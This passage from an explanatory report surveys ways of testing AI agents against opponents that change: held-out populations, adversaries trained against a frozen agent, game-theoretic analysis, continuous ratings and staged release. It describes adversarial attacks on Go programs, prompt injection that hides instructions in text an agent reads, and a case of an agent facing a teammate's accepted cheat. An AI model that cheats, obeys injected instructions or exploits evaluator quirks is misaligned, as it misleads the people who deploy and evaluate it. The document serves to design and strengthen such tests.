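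| Game and opponent | Without the summary | With the summary | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, hardline | 21.9 | 24.5 | +2.5 (−13.1 to 18.6) |
| Negotiation, hardline | 46.9 | 48.8 | +1.9 (−8.4 to 12.2) |
| Persuasion, assertive | 41.8 | 40.3 | −1.5 (−13.0 to 10.2) |
| Persuasion, summary also shapes the agent's messages and purchases | 35.2 | 42.5 | +7.3 (−0.4 to 15.0) |

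Every interval includes zero, so the experiment does not show that the summary helped. The last row is the most promising, but it rests on 194 games. Narrowing its margin to 2 points either way would take about 15 times as many games against the right kind of opponent. Most games did not involve such an opponent, so the experiment would need roughly 13,000 games in total. At the rate Zhang and colleagues collected persuasion games in August, that would take about two days.

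A profile measured in one game was also a poor guide to another. Against hardline opponents, agents without the summary finished near the 22nd percentile in bargaining and the 47th in negotiation, although these figures come from only 21 bargaining games and 50 negotiation games. The profiles describe the opponents the agents met, but do not show whether any opponent had changed strategy because of the agents.

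#### A skill that transferred

The best evidence that training can carry over comes from competition for search rankings. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to revise short documents so that a search engine would rank them higher. The models saw only the order of the documents, not the ranking formula. In tests, they competed over several rounds against other language models, which also revised their documents after seeing each ranking.

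The trained models outperformed models that relied on instructions alone. They also did well under ranking formulas they had not trained with and adapted to strategic opponents. Unlike the pricing algorithms, which had overfitted to one partner, these models had learned to produce text that fits the query, which search engines all reward. Three of the four formulas measured this fit by comparing numerical representations of the query and the document.

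Mordo and colleagues show that the skill persists under a new ranking formula and against opponents that revise their text. But those opponents had not received the same training, so the advantage might shrink once every publisher trains a model this way.

### Owners who adapt over weeks

In each of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how the counterparts could change. Kim and colleagues' users could only switch models, and Wang and colleagues' bots could only look for certain patterns in past moves. An owner whose agent keeps losing money has many more options, including refusing to deal with the winning agent. A simulation that measures time in rounds also cannot show how many days or months a measured score will last.

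GLEE comes closest to the missing experiment because agents on its live platform met opponents that the researchers did not control. But Zhang and colleagues kept their own agents fixed and treated the date of each game mainly as something to adjust for. To detect a response shift, they would have had to compare how the same opponents changed with and without a particular agent present. Fifteen days may also be too short for an agent's owner to notice a problem, build a new version and release it.

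The cases where behavior did carry over have the same limitation. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed honest after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, but that teammate gained nothing by persuading it. In a real market, someone might earn money from every agent that cheats and could spend weeks trying different messages until one worked.

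## Designing tests that allow for adaptation

Although no test can include an opponent that nobody has invented yet, a tester can choose how many populations to try, whether the opponents learn, and how long to keep measuring after release.

### Measuring behavior as a function of the population

Economists can rarely estimate the function $\theta(\lambda)$ from data alone, but someone testing an AI agent can create the regimes on purpose. The tester picks several types of opponent, mixes them in different proportions, runs the agent in each mixture and fits a curve to the scores.

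This takes few runs when agents meet only in pairs and can't see one another's matches, because the tester can then calculate the score in any mixture by reweighting one score per type. If agents can see what others are doing, as in Vaid's teams of programmers, their behavior changes with the mixture, and the tester has to run the actual mixtures. Six types varied in steps of 10 percentage points give 3,003 mixtures, so in practice the tester would run a sample and estimate the rest from the curve.

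The curve is more reliable between the sampled mixtures than beyond them. Suppose the tester measures the score when a share $q$ of opponents bluff, at two values of $q$ that are $h$ apart, and draws a straight line through the results. If the true curve bends by at most $M$ (the largest size of its second derivative), the line is wrong by at most

$$\frac{Mh^2}{8} \text{ between the two points, and } \frac{M\,d\,(d+h)}{2} \text{ at a distance } d \text{ beyond them.}$$

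If the tester measured at 20 and 40 percent and the error in between is at most 1 point, the error could be 8 points at 60 percent and 48 at 100 percent. McKay and Wolf's method for new policy rules has the same weakness far from the policy surprises that economists have measured. Even between the two measured percentages, the bound fails if behavior jumps, for example when many owners switch agents as soon as switching becomes worthwhile.

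The curve leaves out any decision rule that nobody included in the test. The tester can still bound the effect of missing rules on an agent's average score if the agent's possible scores have known limits. Tit-for-tat can't score below 9 or above 30 in a ten-round match, whatever the opponent does. If it scores 30 against the known types and a tenth of opponents are of unknown types, its average must lie between 27.9 and 30. If an agent could score anywhere between 0 and 50, the same tenth would leave a range of 5 points.

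### Holding out whole populations

A developer who knows the test population can tune an agent to it, even unintentionally. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that interact in groups, addresses this by holding back whole populations. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) builds each test from a *substrate* (the rules and setting of a game) and a *background population* of agents. Only the rewards of the agents under test, called the *focal* players, count. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that the focal players already know the substrate, so the test measures how they cope with unfamiliar agents rather than unfamiliar rules.

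The focal agents outnumber the others in *resident* mode and are outnumbered in *visitor* mode. The two modes can give very different results. A single always-defect agent among nine cooperators scores 50 in each ten-round match. With nine always-defect agents and one cooperator, each defector averages only 14.4 per match, because it mostly meets other defectors. A tester can use visitor mode to approximate a small release and resident mode to approximate an agent that dominates the market.

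The 2024 Concordia contest applied this design to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the contest, in which 25 teams submitted agents. The agents haggled over prices, organized strikes and negotiated alliances between villages, all in text. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with unfamiliar characters. The best agents also had to deal with one another.

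The average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline. Agents had particular trouble in scenarios that called for persuasion or discouraging antisocial behavior. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The more lasting finding is that several participants reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation, which Smith and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting.

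The average score's standard error of 0.005 applies to these 14 scenarios, not to new ones. If average scores differ between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimated average over all similar scenarios has a standard error of about 0.05. Running more games in the same 14 would not reduce this error. The tester needs more populations, preferably built by people who don't share the tester's ideas about how opponents behave.

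A held-out population is also no longer really held out once developers have seen the results, because they can adjust their agents to do better next time. And since its members existed before the test, none of them can have adapted to the agent. The design therefore covers composition shifts but not response shifts.

### Training an opponent against the agent

To measure how badly a response shift could hurt an agent, a tester can freeze it and train an opponent to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent's exploitability is

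$$\text{exploitability}(a) = v - \min_b u(a,b)$$

where $v$ is what a perfect player could guarantee itself and $u(a,b)$ is what agent $a$ earns against opponent $b$. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is zero. The earlier player who chose rock 40 percent of the time loses an average of 0.1 points a round to an opponent that always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0.1.

In larger games nobody can check every opponent. Training an opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained one might do more damage.

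#### The attack on superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. A new program, the adversary, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random play, so it trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

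The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. It trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9 percent of games against a version that didn't search ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and repeated the training. The second adversary lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It trained with less than 14 percent of KataGo's computation and won over 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Yet human amateurs could beat both adversaries. A tester who ranked Go players by their results against a normal range of opponents would have placed the adversaries near the bottom and had no reason to expect them to beat KataGo.

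Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defenses for Go programs and then trained new adversaries against each, so that the attacks could adapt to the defenses.

| Defense | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Wang and colleagues) | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on positions from known attacks | 512 | 91% |
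| Training on positions from known attacks, later version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds of attack and defense, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's computing budget, won 81 percent of games. A tester who had kept testing with only the earlier attacks would have considered the problem nearly solved.

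That adversary won only 4 percent of games once the program searched more deeply, but a different one won 42 percent against a far deeper search. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. Testers should report the effort put into an attack along with its result, because the defenses did increase the effort an attack required.

The same approach is now common in testing defenses against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks adapted to its defense succeeded 2.9 percent of the time on a small model. The successful attacks took a median of 19 attempts at improvement, compared with 11 for an earlier defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically searches for new attacks on whatever defense a system uses.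 The defenses that held up best against it restricted where an agent could get the details of an action, such as the account number for a payment, instead of trying to recognize malicious text.

This partly answers the objection that the set of possible strategies is open-ended. If a purchasing agent's software blocks any payment above 500 dollars, no seller can take more than that in one purchase, even with a trick nobody has thought of. A tester can establish such a limit without listing the strategies sellers might use.

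#### When the rival isn't an enemy

In Go, the opponent's best play is also the most harmful to the agent. A rival in a market usually wants profit, and the most profitable strategy may not be the most harmful one, so the tester has to state the rival's aim. Tit-for-tat, for example, earns 27 points against its best response, which defects only in the last round. An opponent that only wanted to hurt it would always defect, leaving it with 9. The score of 27 is relevant to ordinary competition, and the score of 9 to sabotage.

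Training a capable opponent can also take a lot of computing, and the tester has to repeat the training for every version of the agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs less computing. It searches for game situations in which an agent blunders, without training an opponent. This can find weak points faster, but it doesn't show whether a real opponent could steer the agent into them.

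### Finding where the adjustments settle

Training an opponent against one frozen agent shows what the first response to that agent might be. The agent's owner may then respond, and so may everyone else. Empirical game-theoretic analysis looks for points where these responses could stop. Luo and colleagues used it to let sellers choose their pricing algorithms. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys about twenty years of work on the method.

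The analyst chooses a few strategies, simulates every pairing and enters the average payoffs in a table. The analyst then finds the table's Nash equilibria and looks for a strategy outside the table that would earn more against an equilibrium. If there is one, the analyst adds it and repeats the process.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with only tit-for-tat and always-defect, universal tit-for-tat and universal defection are both equilibria, because a player who switched alone would earn less in either case. Searching for something better against tit-for-tat turns up a "late defector", which plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects. Adding it gives this table, with the row player's points:

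| | Against tit-for-tat | Against late defector | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Late defector | 32 | 28 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 14 | 10 |

Everyone playing tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium, because a late defector earns 32 against it. If everyone is a late defector, each earns 28, and no other strategy in the table would earn more against them. But a player who defects in the last two rounds would earn 30 against a late defector. The analyst adds that strategy, then one that defects in the last three rounds, and so on. Each addition lowers the payoff in the cooperative equilibrium by 2 points. After nine additions, always-defect is the only equilibrium left, and everyone earns 10.

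So the predicted payoff is 30, 28 or 10, depending on when the analyst stops adding strategies. Even 10 may not be the best forecast, because real owners may never reason that far ahead, and the chain wouldn't start if players didn't know which round was the last. At any stage, the analyst can report how much a player could gain by switching from the equilibrium to the best alternative found so far. For universal tit-for-tat, that gain is 2 points.

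The table also doesn't show which of several equilibria a population will reach. To investigate this, an analyst can assume that users gradually copy whoever earns more, and see where different starting populations end up. In the table with only tit-for-tat and always-defect, tit-for-tat spreads if its initial share is above 1 in 17, or about 6 percent, and dies out if it is below that. Wellman and colleagues describe research that judges strategies by how large a range of starting populations leads to them. A company that knows roughly what mix of strategies its users follow today can then rule out some equilibria, even if it can't determine which one they will reach.

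The number of strategy combinations to test rises quickly with the number of players. If all players have the same role, twenty strategies make 210 combinations in a two-player game and 42,504 in a five-player game.

#### Automating the search

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, automates the cycle. At each step, a learning algorithm trains a best response to the current equilibrium mixture of strategies, and the program adds it to the table. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the best responses as computer code. They ran 20 rounds on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws, then tested the resulting mixtures against 43 bots from old programming competitions.

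The table shows the average result against all the bots (higher is better) and the loss to the most damaging one (lower is better).

| Player | Average score | Loss to worst bot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that predicts the opponent's next move | 193 | 67 |
| Code, revised when it was losing | 160 | 38 |
| Code, improved by a large evolutionary search | 51 | 25 |
| Standard PSRO with a neural network | −109 | 423 |

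The language model that predicted moves had the best average result, but the code from the evolutionary search lost the least to its toughest opponent, though the margin of error was wide. Hennes and colleagues explain that the search concentrates on strong opponents because weak ones drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so it gives up chances to exploit weak bots. A buyer might prefer the language model if they expect opponents to stay as they are, and the evolved code if they expect opponents to improve.

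The poor result for standard PSRO shows that the procedure guarantees little when the learning algorithm finds poor responses. The column for the worst bot covers only these 43 bots, and a bot trained specifically against the language model might win by much more than 67.

### Evaluators that change with the agents

A developer who improves an agent through hundreds of revisions needs a score after each one. If that score always comes from games against the same opponents, the revisions may exploit those opponents' quirks. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator change as well. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that plays capture the flag with three boats on each side. Whenever a rewrite became the new champion, it joined the pool of opponents that later versions had to beat. The evaluator also doubled the weight of the opponent the champion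 did worst against. With five equally weighted opponents, for example, that opponent would go from 20 to 40 percent of the score and the others would drop to 15 percent each.

Li and colleagues compared this system, called FAMOU, with two that kept their opponents fixed. All three ran for 400 rounds with the same language model and then played five opponents they had trained against and five they hadn't.

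| System | Win rate, familiar opponents | Win rate, unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve (fixed opponents) | 78% | 34% |
| FAMOU (changing opponents) | 74% | 62% |
| OpenEvolve (fixed opponents) | 69% | 31% |

On familiar opponents alone, ShinkaEvolve would have come first. The five unfamiliar opponents show that much of its success did not carry over.

It is less clear that FAMOU did better because its opponents changed. FAMOU also confirmed each champion with 20 games per opponent, because results from only three games barely correlated with longer tests. When Li and colleagues removed this check, the final score fell by 26 percent. Removing the changing opponents lowered it by 14 percent, which could be chance, and they ran each variant only once. FAMOU also used more computing than its competitors.

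An evaluator that changes also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. A version that wins 60 percent of its games in June may be better than one that won 70 percent in March, if the opponents have improved. Li and colleagues dealt with this by also testing every system against the same ten opponents. A full round of these tests took about ten hours.

#### Comparing versions against stored opponents

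*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) tests changes to an agent's strategies against past opponents. Four agents running on the same language model bid against each other in auctions, and each keeps a short list of written strategies. After every round of auctions, the model proposes changes to each agent's list. The old and new lists then face the same opponents, drawn from the last eight rounds, with the same random values for the items on sale. The agent adopts a change only if it raises the average payoff by a set margin.

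Using the same opponents and random values for both lists removes much of the luck from the comparison. If $X$ is the new list's payoff and $Y$ the old one's, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

A valuable item raises both payoffs, so the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. In the auctions, this halved the variance, so a tester would need only half as many auctions for the same precision.

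In theory, each bidder should offer 75 percent of what the item is worth to it. After 15 rounds, the bids of agents that used the test differed from this rule by an average of 0.057, on a scale where items are worth between 0 and 1. The bids of agents that accepted revisions without the test differed by 0.133. The four agents that used the test had started fairly close to the rule and mostly stayed there, adopting about one change per round as a group, while the others adopted almost four. The experiment shows that the test is associated with fewer harmful changes. Zhang and colleagues did not include a group that refused every change, which might also have done well.

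Stored opponents can also help a tester find out why a score has changed. Suppose an agent scored 60 in spring, and a new version scores 55 in autumn. The tester runs the old version against the autumn opponents, and it scores 48. The changes in the opponents therefore lowered the old version's score by 12 points, and the new version does 7 points better than the old one against the same opponents. Without the extra run, the new version would have looked worse than the old one. But an archive contains only past opponents, and the tester cannot rerun one that depended on a model its developer has since withdrawn.

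### Continuous rating

Testers can also keep adding opponents as they appear. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe how Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle do this for language models in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. Each model $i$ gets a strength $\gamma_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

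The published rating is $400\log_{10}\gamma_i$ plus a constant. Gemini 4 Carbon leads at 424, 63 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, which corresponds to winning about 59 percent of matches between the two.

The scheduler saves money by skipping matches that would add little information. Every few minutes it calculates the confidence level for which of two models is stronger. The pair plays its full quota of 100 matches at up to 95 percent confidence. The quota falls to 78 at 98 percent and to zero near certainty. If later results cast doubt on the order, the matches resume. The exercise cost 1.44 million dollars, compared with 3.81 million if every pair had played its full quota.

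Between the first release and the latest, the number of models grew from 23 to 39. Adding a model cost about $40,000 on average. Among the 15 models that stayed the same, none moved more than one place relative to the other 14. GPT-5.5, which led the first release, dropped from 311 points to 284 and is now fifth. New opponents may have caused the drop, but the testers had also updated the software around some of the models.

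Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings depend on the pool of models and that using a single number means assuming strength is *transitive*, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. The Go adversary breaks this assumption. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. If the usual winner in each pairing wins 97 percent of the games and all pairs play equally often, all three get the same rating, which predicts a 50 percent chance of winning for each side in every match. A table of results by pair would have shown the cycle.

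The models in this system also have fixed weights, and no developer loses money when its model loses at poker. Continuous rating accounts for changes in which models exist, but it doesn't measure whether rivals change in response to a particular agent.

### Staged release

A company can measure that only by releasing the agent, and it can do so in stages to limit the harm. Suppose it operates in 40 separate regional markets. It picks half of them at random and lets the agent handle 20 percent of transactions in those markets and 1 percent in the rest. Economists call this a *randomized saturation* design.

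Suppose the agent's average score falls over twelve weeks from 30 to 27 in the 1 percent markets and from 29 to 20 in the 20 percent markets. The 3-point fall roughly measures the drift that would have happened anyway, which leaves 6 points of the 9-point fall for the response to the wider release. The company should also run a few copies of an unchanging reference agent in both groups. If the reference agent's score falls too, the opponents have changed, and a fault in the new agent isn't the whole explanation.

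A trial that kept every market at 1 percent would have missed the response, because owners gain little by adjusting to a rare agent. The order of release may also matter. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, models' market shares differed depending on which model arrived late.

The comparison also fails if opponents operate in every market. A rival that retrains its agent on data from the 20 percent markets will probably release the new version everywhere. Scores then fall in both groups, and the company mistakes part of the response for drift. The company could check whether the date scores fell in all markets matches one of the rival's release dates, but this is weaker evidence than random assignment. Some owners may also wait to adjust until the company's full release, when adjusting is worth more to them. And twelve weeks may be too short for a rival that needs six months to build a new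 agent.

Unlike the other designs, staged release doesn't require anyone to list possible strategies, because real opponents supply them. But it reveals only the strategies they have found so far, and customers in the trial are exposed to any harm those strategies cause.

### What to report instead of one score

A tester who has used several of these designs can publish more than an average. For the two agents in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a short report could look like this:

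| | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Original test population | 32 | 30 |
| Range with 0 to 50% cooperators and the rest tit-for-tat | 14 to 32 | 30 |
| Against a rival that maximizes its own score | 10 | 27 |
| Lowest possible score | 10 | 9 |

Always-defect does best on the first line, but a buyer who sees the second and third would probably choose tit-for-tat. The second line is useful only because it names the populations. Without the names, the buyer couldn't tell whether the range of 14 to 32 covered their own market.

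In a game this small, the tester can calculate the lowest possible score exactly. For a real agent, the worst case will usually be the worst result found so far, and the report should state how much effort went into the search. Another tester can check a claim such as "An opponent trained for 500 hours reduced the profit by 40 percent" and try to find a larger loss. The report can also give any hard limit that the agent's software imposes, such as the 500-dollar cap on payments.

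The report should also state the conditions under which its figures stop holding. For example, always-defect outscores tit-for-tat only while cooperators make up at least 44 percent of the population. A company usually can't observe its opponents' decision rules, but it can track the score of a reference agent. If single-match scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 400 matches a week has a standard error of 0.5 points. An alarm set at a change of three standard errors, or 1.5 points, would go off by mistake about once in seven years of weekly checks. It would catch a real 2-point fall in the first week about five times out of six.

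The alarm won't detect a new kind of opponent that exploits the tested agent but not the reference agent, so the report also needs an expiry date. That date should depend on how fast the other agents change. If rivals release new versions every few months, a year-old score was measured against agents that have mostly been replaced.
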